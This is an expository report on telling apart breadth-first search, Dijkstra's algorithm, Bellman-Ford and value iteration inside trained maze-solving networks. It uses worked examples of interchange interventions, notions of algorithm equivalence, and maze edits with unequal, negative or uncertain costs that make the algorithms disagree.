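# Telling apart search algorithms that give the same answers: counterfactual inputs and interventions on mazes and graphs

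## Four shortest-path algorithms and how a network is tested for one of them

A shortest-path algorithm finds the shortest route between two places in a system of connected places, such as a road map, a computer network or a maze. Breadth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm, the Bellman-Ford algorithm and value iteration are four textbook examples. They differ in what they store and how they update it, but they all compute the same distances on a maze where every step has the same length.

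That agreement is a problem when studying neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour by adjusting numerical weights on examples, without anyone writing the procedure down. A network that solves every maze has learned some procedure, but we cannot tell which one from its correct answers. This matters in practice because the four algorithms behave differently when the maze changes in certain ways or something disturbs the computation partway through. Someone who knew the procedure could predict what the network will do in those cases.

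In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained a network with about 10,000 weights on mazes of 9 by 9 cells, and it then solved all 1,000 test mazes of 201 by 201 cells. The network is a grid of identical small units. Each unit reads only its own state and the states of the eight units around it, so information has to travel cell by cell. Activity visibly spreads down the corridors and then retreats from the dead ends, which Etcheverry and colleagues liken to breadth-first search. The resemblance is weak evidence for breadth-first search in particular, because the other three algorithms also spread outward through a maze in nearly the same way. Every training maze also had exactly one solution, and a procedure that blocks off dead ends until one corridor is left, without measuring any distances, solves every maze of that kind too.

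### Mazes as graphs

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. In a maze's graph, each open cell is a node, and an edge joins any two open cells with a passage between them. A wall is a missing edge. On a square grid, a cell has at most four neighbours, one on each side.

Numeroso (2024), in *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks*, defines a path as a sequence of nodes in which an edge joins each node to the next. If every edge has a numerical weight, the length of a path is the sum of its edges' weights, and a shortest path between two cells is one with the smallest length. In an unweighted maze, every weight is 1, so the length is the number of steps. The distance of a cell is the length of a shortest path to it from a fixed anchor cell, which has distance 0. A cell that no path from the anchor reaches has infinite distance.

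Here is a maze of eight open cells around a block of wall, with the anchor in the top left corner and each cell's distance filled in:

```
0  1  2
1  #  3
2  3  4
```

The bottom right corner is four steps away, and two paths of that length reach it, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, so the shortest path is not unique. An algorithm can recover a shortest path from the distances by starting at the far end and repeatedly stepping to a neighbour whose distance is one lower. If two neighbours qualify, it needs a tie-break rule.

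The tie-break matters a good deal on real benchmarks such as Maze-Hard, a widely used set of 30 by 30 mazes with loops. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) reports that every maze in its development training set has at least 512 equally short paths. The benchmark accepts only the one that breadth-first search finds when it looks at neighbours in the order down, left, right, up. Distances are therefore safer to compare, because a network can return a shortest path and still be marked wrong for breaking ties differently.

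Loops do help the investigator rule out dead-end filling, which cannot determine which side of a loop is shorter. The network in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* solves 99.9% of the Maze-Hard test mazes with the help of a hidden layer that settles into something like a map of distances, and the version without such a layer solves none. This is decent evidence that the network uses distances, but it doesn't show how the network computes them, because all four algorithms end with a map of distances.

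### The four algorithms

In the pseudocode below, `a` is the anchor cell and `w(u,v)` is the weight of the edge from `u` to `v`, which is always 1 in an unweighted maze. A cell's label is the distance the algorithm currently holds for it. At the start, the anchor has label 0 and every other cell has label infinity.

**Breadth-first search** works outward from the anchor one layer at a time.

```
visited = {a};  frontier = {a};  k = 0
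while frontier is not empty:
    k = k + 1
    next = all unvisited neighbours of frontier cells
    label[v] = k for every v in next
    add next to visited;  frontier = next
```

Breadth-first search stores the labels, the set of visited cells, and the frontier, which is the set of cells it reached in the latest round and will expand next. The code uses no edge weights. A cell's label is the number of the round in which the search first reached it. This equals the distance only if all edges have the same weight, so breadth-first search is an algorithm for unweighted graphs. Textbook versions usually take cells one by one from a queue. The version Numeroso gives does this too, and it records only whether the search can reach a cell. The version here expands a whole layer at once and records the layer's number, so it visits the same cells and also yields the distances.

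**Dijkstra's algorithm**, from 1959, handles edges of unequal cost.

```
queue = all cells;  settled = {}
while queue is not empty:
    u = the cell in queue with the smallest label
    move u from queue to settled
    for each neighbour v of u still in queue:
        label[v] = min(label[v], label[u] + w(u,v))
```

The queue here is a priority queue, a store that always returns the entry with the smallest label. Once a cell leaves the queue, it is settled, meaning the algorithm never revises its label. To see why, suppose `u` has the smallest label in the queue. Any route to `u` that the algorithm has not yet counted must pass through some other cell still in the queue, whose label is at least as large, and the remaining edges cannot lower the total. That last step fails if an edge has negative weight, which is why Dijkstra's algorithm requires weights of zero or more. Each pass through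 the loop settles one cell, even when several cells share the smallest label, as often happens on an unweighted maze. For comparison with the other three algorithms, all the passes that settle cells with the same label count as one round.

**Bellman-Ford** does without the queue and the settled set. It stores labels and nothing else, and it updates every cell in every round.

```
repeat:
    old = label
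    for every cell v:
        label[v] = min( old[v],
                        min over neighbours u of old[u] + w(u,v) )
until label = old
```

Each cell compares its old label with the shortest distance available through any neighbour and keeps the smaller. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković, 2023) uses this form. Many textbooks instead go through the edges one at a time and overwrite labels as they go, so a new label can affect several cells within one pass. The final distances are the same but the intermediate ones may differ, so it is important to settle on the version in which all cells update at once.

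Bellman-Ford can handle negative weights because no label is final until the algorithm stops. It fails only when the graph has a cycle whose weights sum to less than zero, because each lap around the cycle lowers the total and no shortest path exists. Without such a cycle, it finds the right distances in a graph of n cells in at most n − 1 rounds, because a shortest path never has to visit a cell twice.

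Mirjanić and colleagues point out that the Bellman-Ford update has the same form as one step of a graph neural network, in which each node combines its own state with a summary of its neighbours' states. This gives some reason to expect trained networks to use Bellman-Ford, but not a strong one, because a small change to the formula gives the fourth algorithm.

**Value iteration** comes from the theory of decisions with uncertain outcomes. There the label of a state is the expected cost of reaching the goal from it under the best choice of moves:

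```
label[s] = min over moves m of
           cost(s,m) + sum over s' of P(s' | s,m) * label[s']
```

`P(s' | s,m)` is the probability that move `m` in state `s` leads to state `s'`. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. The label of a cell one step from the goal then satisfies L = 1 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × L, so L = 1.25. Value iteration finds these labels by applying the formula to all states repeatedly until the labels stop changing.

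In an ordinary maze each move leads to one neighbour with certainty, so the sum shrinks to a single label:

```
repeat:
    old = label
    for every cell v except a:
        label[v] = min over neighbours u of old[u] + w(u,v)
until label = old
```

The anchor keeps its label of 0. In the decision setting, the anchor would be the goal and the labels would measure the remaining distance to it. This equals the distance from the anchor in a maze where passages work in both directions and have the same length each way. Value iteration stores only labels, as Bellman-Ford does, but its update omits `old[v]`, so a cell recomputes its label from its neighbours alone.

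### Testing a claim about a network

One way to look for any of this inside a network is to train a probe, a small separate model that reads some quantity, such as the distance of a cell, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. They found the same problem in BERT, a language model they had trained to judge how the truth of one sentence bears on the truth of another. Probes found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location they tried, but changing the activity had the right effect on the answer at only a small number of locations.

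Their alternative is to write down a candidate algorithm, look for the parts of the network that might correspond to its variables, and change those parts to see whether the output changes as the candidate predicts.

Comparing a network with an algorithm requires a common description of both, which a causal model provides. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes its value from other variables. For Bellman-Ford, the variables are the labels after each round and the mechanism is the update line in the pseudocode. For a network, the variables are the activations of its units and the mechanisms are the weighted sums and other functions that produce them. An intervention replaces the mechanism of a chosen variable with a constant. This overwrites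 an intermediate value during a run, then lets the run continue so that the change affects everything computed from that value.

The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues explains the test with a hypothetical network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The candidate algorithm computes x + y and then adds z, and the hypothesis is that some location L in the network holds x + y. The investigator alters a run on one input, the base, using a value from a run on another input, the donor. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the donor is (4, 5, 6). Without the change, the output on the base is 6. Replacing x + y in the candidate's base run with its value from the donor run, 9, changes the candidate's output to 9 + 3 = 12. The investigator then makes the same change in the network by recording the activity at L during a run on the donor and pasting it in at L during a run on the base. If L holds x +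 y and the network uses it as the candidate does, the network will also output 12.

This operation is an interchange intervention, or swap for short. Unlike other interventions, it does not require the investigator to know how the network encodes "9" in its activations, because the donor run supplies the pattern.

A single swap can be less informative than it looks. The pair above gives 12 for x + y, but it would also give 12 if L held y + z (1 + 11) or x + z (2 + 10), because each donor number exceeds its base number by the same amount. Changing the donor to (4, 6, 9) separates the three:

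| What L holds | Output with donor (4, 5, 6) | Output with donor (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and donor. If the network and the candidate agree on every pair, and on the corresponding swaps for the location that holds z, the candidate is an exact description of the network at that level of detail. Larger problems have too many pairs to run them all, so choosing which pairs to run becomes part of the experiment.

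The hypothesis about L is an alignment, a map from the algorithm's variables to the parts of the network's activity that stand for them. Every swap tests a candidate and an alignment together, so when a swap fails, either may be wrong. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that has two hidden units and computes "p and q" correctly on all four inputs. The obvious alignment pairs the first unit with p and the second with q. In one swap, the base input has p false and q true, and the donor has both true. Copying p from the donor should change the answer to true. But copying the first unit's activity gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the network answers "true" only when this sum is positive, so the answer stays false.

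The candidate is nevertheless right. The two units hold p and q in mixed form, equivalent to rotating the coordinate axes by 20 degrees. If we reverse the rotation and copy the first coordinate in the new system, every swap gives the predicted result. An investigator who had tried only single units would have rejected a correct description. It is harder to guard against the opposite error, where a sufficiently flexible alignment makes a wrong candidate pass.

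Trained networks rarely match a candidate algorithm on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested swaps after which the network and the candidate give the same output. In their paper on causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues credit the measure to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). If base and donor are always the same input, each swap copies a value onto itself, and IIA is just how often the network and the candidate agree without any intervention. That test would give all four algorithms the same score on unweighted mazes.

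A high IIA can also come from swaps that the candidate predicts will have no effect. In the addition example, the donor (2, 1, 7) has the same x + y as the base (1, 2, 3), so the candidate predicts no change, and even a location with no influence on the output passes. The BERT experiments therefore concentrated on pairs for which the swap changes the candidate's output. An IIA figure means little without some indication of how many of its swaps change that output.

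For a maze network, the base and donor are two mazes, and the variables are whatever the candidate algorithm stores. To show that a network runs breadth-first search, one has to find activity that corresponds to the frontier and the visited set. For Dijkstra's algorithm, one has to find counterparts to the queue and the settled cells. Bellman-Ford and value iteration require only labels, and they differ in whether a cell's new label depends on its old one. Labels are probably the easiest of these variables to find, but finding them would be consistent with all four algorithms.

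## Three senses in which two algorithms can be the same

If all four algorithms fill a maze with the same distances, whether they count as different algorithms depends on what we require two algorithms to have in common. Two algorithms are output-equivalent if they return the same answer on every input. They are trace-equivalent if they also pass through the same intermediate states, up to a one-to-one recoding, a fixed rule that turns each state of one into a state of the other and back without loss. They are intervention-equivalent if, when we overwrite a value in one run and make the corresponding change in the other, the two runs also correspond from then on.

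Each relation is stricter than the one before. Intervention equivalence implies trace equivalence, because it covers the case where nothing is changed, and trace equivalence implies output equivalence, because the answer comes from the final state. The first two are old ideas. The entry *Algorithms, equivalence of*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, defines equivalent algorithms as those that give the same results on the same inputs, and adds that a definition may also include the history of the computation.

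Trace equivalence means very little unless we restrict the recoding. The maze is part of every state, so a recoding could use a separate dictionary for each maze that pairs the two algorithms' states after each round. Any two algorithms that take the same number of rounds and never repeat a state would then count as trace equivalent, however little they had in common. To prevent this, the recoding must work cell by cell and use the same rule for every maze. A cell's new value may depend only on its old value and the round number.

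Philosophers met the same difficulty in asking what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces the problem to Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that if we may match whole physical states to whole computational states as we please, claims about computation become trivial. David Chalmers responded by breaking the state into parts and requiring a counterpart for each. In a maze, the natural parts are the cells.

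### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists needed these distinctions because they could record a person's answers but not the steps that led to them. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, uses "weak equivalence" for a match in input and output only. Strong equivalence requires a model to reach the output by the same algorithm as the person. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines strong equivalence more precisely. Every intermediate state of one procedure must have exactly one counterpart in the other, and whenever the first procedure goes from one state to another, the second must go between their counterparts. This definition is trace equivalence without the cell-by-cell restriction.

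Since nobody could observe the intermediate states directly, Pylyshyn looked for indirect signs of them. One is how the amount of work varies with the input. It must vary in the same way for two strongly equivalent procedures, although two different procedures could also happen to agree on this. Buller gives the example of a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg. People saw a list of one to six digits and, two seconds later, had to say whether a given digit had been on it. A search that stops at the first match and a search that always reads to the end give the same answers. Response times grew with the length of the list but did not depend on where the digit was in it, which suggests that people read to the end.

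For shortest paths, this kind of evidence depends on what counts as a step. In a straight corridor of n cells with the anchor at one end, breadth-first search expands each cell once, for a total of n expansions. Bellman-Ford needs n − 1 rounds to reach the far end and one more to check that nothing has changed. It updates all n cells in each round, for a total of n² updates. The difference is large on a machine that handles one cell at a time. In a network that updates every cell at once, a round takes the same time however many labels change, and both algorithms take n rounds. Pylyshyn argues more generally that no description of a process is neutral, because every algorithm presupposes some set of basic operations.

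With a neural network we can at least record the intermediate states. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tested a way of comparing these states on networks whose procedures they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so they were close to output-equivalent. They then compared the networks' internal activity, allowing for linear recodings, on a scale where 1 means the comparison cannot distinguish two procedures. The score averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

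That is encouraging for procedures whose intermediate states differ as much as a sorted list and a count, but the four shortest-path algorithms are much harder to tell apart.

### Why the four traces match

This maze has six open cells, with the anchor at A:

```
A  C  E  F
B  D  #  #
```

B and C are one step from A, D and E are two steps away, and F is three. D has two shortest paths, one through B and one through C. After each round, Bellman-Ford holds these labels:

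| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | ∞ |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The pattern also holds on every unweighted, undirected graph. After round k, each cell within k steps of the anchor is labeled with its true distance, and every other cell is labeled infinity. L(k) denotes this arrangement of labels. The claim is that all four algorithms pass through L(0), L(1), L(2) and so on.

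As Mount explains in *Graph Shortest Paths*, we can treat an undirected edge as two directed edges, one each way. The proof then needs two facts about any cell at distance j, where j is at least 1:

1. It has a neighbour at distance j − 1, namely the cell just before it on a shortest path.
2. It has no neighbour closer to the anchor than j − 1, since one more step from such a neighbour would reach the cell in fewer than j steps.

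**Bellman-Ford** starts in L(0). Suppose it holds L(k) after round k. In round k + 1, if a cell's distance j is between 1 and k + 1, then by fact 1 it has a neighbour with label j − 1, which offers j, and by fact 2 no neighbour offers less. The cell's old label is either j or infinity, so its new label is j. If a cell is more than k + 1 steps away, all its neighbours are more than k steps away and still have infinity, so the cell keeps infinity too. The anchor keeps 0, because its neighbours never offer less than 1. The labels after round k + 1 are therefore L(k + 1), and by induction the claim holds for every round.

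UConn's *Lecture 7* (2018) presents Bellman-Ford as a search for the shortest path that uses only one edge, then at most two, and so on. In an unweighted graph, a path of at most k edges exists exactly when the distance is at most k.

**Value iteration** also starts in L(0), and the same argument applies even though its update leaves out the cell's old label. Once a cell has its true distance j, every later round gives it j again because the neighbour that supplied that value still has j − 1, so leaving out the old label changes nothing. The anchor would be the one exception, since an update from its neighbours would give it 2 or infinity, but value iteration never updates the anchor.

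**Breadth-first search** has the cells at distance k as its frontier after round k. Their unvisited neighbours are exactly the cells at distance k + 1, because every cell at that distance borders the frontier (fact 1) and every closer cell has already been visited. The search labels these neighbours k + 1 and leaves the remaining unvisited cells at infinity, so the resulting labelling is L(k + 1).

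**Dijkstra's algorithm** takes one cell at a time from its queue, so we have to choose when to compare its labels with L(k). For k at least 1, we compare them just before it takes its first cell at distance k. When k = 1, it has taken only the anchor, and the anchor's neighbours have label 1, so the labels are L(1). Now suppose the labels are L(k) just before the algorithm takes its first cell at distance k. The smallest label in the queue is k, so it takes the cells with that label next. For each one, it tries to give the neighbours the label k + 1, which can replace an infinity but cannot lower a finite label. No new label of k appears, so it takes every cell at distance k before any farther cell. By then every cell at distance k + 1 has label k + 1, so the labels are L(k + 1).

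On the six-cell maze, Dijkstra's algorithm may take the cells in the order A, B, C, D, E, F. Just before it takes B, D and F, its labels match the table's rows for rounds 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

The match also covers the other things these algorithms store. After round k, the visited set is the set of cells with finite labels, and the frontier is the set of cells with label k. Just before Dijkstra's algorithm takes its first cell at distance k, the settled cells are those with labels below k. Each cell's membership in these sets can be computed from its label and the round number. If a network runs undisturbed on mazes of this kind, finding the frontier in its activity with a probe is therefore not evidence that it runs breadth-first search rather than Bellman-Ford.

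### Two versions of value iteration that look different

Value iteration often starts with every label at 0 instead of infinity, and in practice it often uses rewards instead of costs. Both changes produce unfamiliar numbers, but these are recodings of the same trace.

Starting from zero, a cell at distance d has the label min(d, k) after round k, provided the anchor can reach every cell. This is true at round 0. If it holds after round k, a cell other than the anchor next receives 1 plus the smallest of its neighbours' labels. Its nearest neighbour is at distance d − 1, so the new label is 1 + min(d − 1, k) = min(d, k + 1). On the six-cell maze:

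| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

After round k, a label below k is a true distance, while a label of k means only that the distance is at least k. Replacing each k with infinity gives the labels that Bellman-Ford had one round earlier. For example, D, E and F all have the label 2 after round 2, and changing those labels to infinity gives 0, 1, 1, ∞, ∞, ∞, which are Bellman-Ford's labels after round 1.

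The recoding needs the round number because the rows for rounds 3 and 4 are identical, but F's label of 3 stands for infinity in round 3 and for a true distance in round 4. A rising count in the far cells of a network, where Bellman-Ford would have infinity, is not evidence against a shortest-path algorithm.

In the version with rewards, reaching the anchor is worth 1, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount g between 0 and 1. The anchor's value stays at 1 and every other cell starts at 0. In each round, each of these other cells is set to g times the largest value among its neighbours. After round k, a cell at distance d has the value g^d if d is at most k, and 0 otherwise. With g = 0.5, after round 2, the six cells have the values 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.

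The translation replaces each label x with g^x, and infinity with 0. Adding 1 to a label corresponds to multiplying a value by g, and the smallest label corresponds to the largest value. The two update rules are therefore the same under this translation, whatever labels the cells have, so the discounted version is intervention-equivalent to value iteration started from infinity. Writing 5 into a cell in value iteration has the same effect as writing g^5 into that cell in the discounted version.

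The version that starts from zero matches less completely. If someone writes a 5 into a cell after round 2, the next minimum will take any neighbouring 2 over the 5, even where that 2 stands for infinity.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof compares labels at the ends of rounds. Within a round, the algorithms can differ, and so can two runs of the same algorithm. When Dijkstra's algorithm takes B before C in the six-cell maze, D receives its label before E does, and the labels are briefly 0, 1, 1, 2, ∞, ∞. Bellman-Ford is never in this state at the end of a round. If Dijkstra's algorithm takes C first, D and E receive their labels in the same step and this state never occurs. Breadth-first search with an ordinary queue behaves the same way.

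Updating labels in place also breaks the match. Suppose Bellman-Ford goes through the cells in the order A to F and overwrites each label immediately. B and C become 1, D and E can use those labels at once, and F becomes 3 before the first pass is over. In the order F to A, the same program takes three passes and reproduces the table exactly. The lecture slides *single source shortest path* state that, in either order, a cell whose shortest path has i edges has its true distance after i passes. More distant cells may already have theirs by then, and only simultaneous updates rule that out regardless of order.

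Ties do not affect the labels, but many programs also store each cell's predecessor, the neighbour that supplied its label. In the slides' version, the program replaces a cell's predecessor only when it finds a strictly shorter route, so it keeps the first of any equally short routes. D's predecessor is B or C, depending on which the program handles first. Two traces that include predecessors can therefore differ even when all their labels agree.

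The algorithms also stop for different reasons. The labels in the six-cell maze are complete after round 3. Bellman-Ford and value iteration run a fourth round to check that nothing changes. Breadth-first search uses a fourth round to find that F has no unvisited neighbours, and Dijkstra's algorithm still has to take F from its queue. A program that looks for one particular cell may stop much earlier. If a maze has a sealed-off region of two or more cells, value iteration started from zero never stops, because the labels in that region increase by 1 every round.

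The match itself depends on equal step lengths, and it fails on mazes where some steps cost more than others.

### One algorithm or four?

One could object that algorithms with the same trace are one algorithm described in four ways, and textbooks lend this some support. Slides from CNR (2014) give a generic shortest-path algorithm that relaxes any edge, lowering the label at one end if the route through the other end is shorter, until no edge allows an improvement. Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford are both special cases. *Dijkstra Revisited*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on planning, derives Dijkstra's algorithm from value iteration by observing where the labels change. Cells at infinity are unvisited, cells whose labels have stopped changing need no further processing, and the queue contains the cells in between.

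Even the algorithms' names are used inconsistently. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) defines the Bellman-Ford update as a minimum over neighbours alone, which this report calls value iteration. The paper pairs this update with a network layer that also receives the cell's own previous state. Taken literally, with no exemption for the anchor, the formula would erase the anchor's 0 in the first round.

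Buller answers a similar objection from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, who imagined a computer that ends a calculation by adding 2n − n where a simpler program would add n. Flanagan was willing to accept both programs as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller replies that the two programs imply different intermediate states, so at most one of them can be true of the computer. This reply is persuasive for Flanagan's example, but it does not apply to the four shortest-path algorithms, because their intermediate states agree.

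A stronger reason to distinguish the algorithms is that they respond differently to interventions. In an ordinary run, cells other than the anchor get the same labels whether they use their old ones, as in Bellman-Ford, or ignore them, as in value iteration. But if someone writes a label that is too low into one of these cells, Bellman-Ford keeps it, whereas value iteration recomputes it in the next round.

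Geiger, Harding and Icard give a smaller example of systems that give the same answers until someone intervenes. Both of their circuits take two pairs of items and output whether the pairs are both matched or both mismatched. The first circuit computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The second also computes whether the first pair matches, but it computes its answer directly from all four items. The values in each circuit determine those in the other, so their states correspond one to one.

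Suppose both pairs match, so both circuits answer yes, and someone overwrites the result for the first pair with "mismatch". The first circuit then answers no, but the second still answers yes because its answer never depended on that result. To imitate the intervention in the second circuit, one would also have to replace the rule that computes the answer.

Whether such a replacement is allowed affects which systems count as implementing a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a system implements a computation only if interventions on the two correspond under some translation. Their general definition permits complicated translations that rewrite rules, so by that definition the second circuit implements the first. They acknowledge that many people would deny this, and they argue that stricter translations matter when we want to predict behaviour on new inputs. For the shortest-path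 algorithms, a strict standard is that an intervention overwrites a stored value and leaves every update rule unchanged. Requiring a cell-by-cell recoding already rules out the translation between the two circuits, because that translation has to combine two values to recover one.

These distinctions don't settle what "algorithm" should mean. *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no equivalence relation on programs captures the ordinary notion of the same algorithm, and *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Gurevich and Huggins, 1998) had already argued that the right relation depends on who is asking. Someone who only runs a network without intervening, on mazes with equal steps, can reasonably treat the four algorithms as the same, because all four predict the same labels at the end of each round. The choice among them starts to matter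 when someone edits the maze's costs or overwrites a label partway through a run.

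## Edited inputs that make the algorithms disagree

The most direct way to separate the four algorithms is to edit the maze so that they produce different routes or different intermediate labels. Anyone who can run the network can use edits that change the route, but edits that change only the labels help only if the investigator can find those labels in the network's activity.

### Unequal weights

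In this graph the direct passage from s to t costs 5, and the three passages through a and b cost 1 each:

```
s --5-- t
|       |
1       1
|       |
a --1-- b
```

With the anchor at s, breadth-first search reaches both a and t in round 1 and labels them 1. It returns the direct passage, which has the fewest steps but a weight of 5. The other three algorithms return the route through a and b, which has a total weight of 3, so the output alone distinguishes breadth-first search from the others.

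The weights have to make the route with the fewest steps different from the route with the lowest total weight. If every passage had weight 5, or if the direct passage had weight 2, breadth-first search would return the right route.

A network that takes the lower-weight route may still keep a frontier. Erickson's textbook chapter *Shortest Paths* describes how Edward Moore, who published breadth-first search as a method for finding paths through mazes, adapted it to weighted graphs. He added the weight of each edge instead of 1 and let a cell rejoin the queue when its distance label decreased. The result is a version of Bellman-Ford that expands only the cells whose labels have recently changed.

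Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm are harder to separate. Dijkstra's algorithm settles the cells in the order s, a, b, t, and t's label is 5 after the first step, 5 after the second and 3 after the third. Bellman-Ford gives t the same labels in its first three rounds. A difference appears if we add a cell u beyond t, joined to it by a passage of cost 1:

| Round | Cell Dijkstra settles | t, both algorithms | u, Bellman-Ford | u, Dijkstra |
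|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | 5 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | a | 5 | 6 | ∞ |
| 3 | b | 3 | 6 | ∞ |
| 4 | t | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Bellman-Ford gives u the label 6, based on t's provisional 5, and corrects it later. Dijkstra's algorithm uses the passage from t to u only after settling t, so u never has the label 6. According to lecture slides by Sedgewick and Wayne, also titled *Shortest Paths*, the key difference between the two algorithms is that Dijkstra's relaxes each edge exactly once. Both end with the same distances, so the investigator has to look for the 6 in the network's activity.

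On a graph without a negative cycle, no choice of weights separates Bellman-Ford from value iteration if both start from infinity. In the first round of value iteration no label can rise, because every label except the anchor's is already infinite. The second round therefore starts from labels no higher than those the first round used, so it produces labels no higher than the first round did, and the same holds for every later round. Since a new label is never above the old one, keeping the smaller of the two, as Bellman-Ford does, gives the same result as taking the new one, as value iteration does. *Robust Shortest Path Planning and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (2016) uses this argument to liken value iteration from infinity to Bellman-Ford.

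Starting from zero is different. Bellman-Ford could not start this way, since every cell would keep its 0 forever. Value iteration reaches the right distances from any finite starting labels, a result that *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) credits to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. In the next table the anchor is t, so the labels measure the remaining cost to t in the original four-cell graph:

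| Round | Bellman-Ford: s, a, b | Value iteration from zero: s, a, b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞, ∞, ∞ | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 5, ∞, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 5, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |

Bellman-Ford approaches s's distance from above, through 5, while value iteration approaches it from below, through 1 and 2. Here we cannot recode value iteration's labels into Bellman-Ford's labels from one round earlier, as we could on unweighted mazes. After round 2, value iteration gives both s and a the label 2, but one round earlier Bellman-Ford had 5 for s and ∞ for a, and a single rule cannot turn 2 into both.

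### A negative weight

A negative weight can stand for a move that earns something. It requires a one-way passage, because a two-way one would be a negative cycle. Take four one-way passages, with the anchor at s:

```
s → a    2
s → b    3
b → a   −2
a → c    1
```

The cheapest way to a is through b, for a cost of 1. Dijkstra's algorithm settles s, then settles a with the label 2 and gives c the label 3. When it reaches b and finds the cheaper route, a is no longer open to revision. The final labels are:

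| Algorithm | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dijkstra with a settled set | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Dijkstra with re-entry | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Bellman-Ford, and value iteration from infinity | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Breadth-first search gives a and c the correct costs only because their distances in steps, one and two, happen to equal those costs. The costs of a and c alone therefore can't distinguish it from Bellman-Ford, so the test also has to include b.

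The third row is the version Erickson prefers, in which a cell goes back into the queue whenever its label falls. It is correct on any graph without a negative cycle, although on some graphs the number of relaxations grows exponentially with the number of cells. The edit therefore detects a settled set that the algorithm never reopens. A network that gives the correct labels may still take cells in order of distance, as Dijkstra's algorithm does. Cell c shows whether a correction spreads, because a program that lowered a's label but never expanded a again would end with 1 for a and 3 for c.

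### Uncertain moves

Suppose a door joins s to t. Each attempt to go through it takes one step and succeeds with probability ¼, and a failed attempt leaves the walker at s. As with the slippery floor, the expected number of steps L satisfies L = 1 + ¾L, so L = 4. A corridor from s to t through two other cells takes three steps. Value iteration averages over the outcomes, so it takes the corridor.

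The other three algorithms have no probabilities in their update rules, so their choice depends on how we describe the door in their input. *Determinization* (Röger and Keller, 2018) describes two main ways to remove chance from a planning problem. One keeps a single outcome of each action, usually the most likely. The other keeps all the outcomes and makes each a separate action that the planner can choose.

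If we keep only the most likely outcome, the door never opens, so even breadth-first search takes the corridor and the test can't tell the algorithms apart. If we keep all outcomes, the door is an open passage of cost 1, and all three algorithms go through it. Adding a second test, with a door that opens two times in five, distinguishes these cases. The expected cost of going through that door is 2.5, which is less than the corridor's 3, even though the door is still more likely to stay shut.

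| Treatment of the door | Opens 1 time in 4 | Opens 2 times in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | corridor | door |
| Most likely outcome | corridor | corridor |
| All outcomes | door | door |

Even the pattern in the first row is not unique to value iteration. Vladimirsky (2007), in *Label-setting methods for Multimode Stochastic Shortest Path problems on graphs*, shows how to remove a chance of staying put by dividing the cost of an attempt by the probability of leaving. The first door then becomes an ordinary passage with a cost of 4, and the second becomes one with a cost of 2.5. A network that made this conversion could then pass both tests by running Dijkstra's algorithm or Bellman-Ford.

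A failed move that leads somewhere else makes a stricter test. Suppose a risky move from s takes one step and reaches t half the time, but otherwise drops the walker at x. A safe corridor from s to t takes four steps. If x is four steps from t, the risky route takes 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 steps on average and is better. If we lengthen the route from x to t to ten steps, the average rises to 6 and the corridor is better. The right choice at s changes even though we edited nothing near s, so an algorithm that assigns the risky move a fixed length cannot choose correctly in both mazes.

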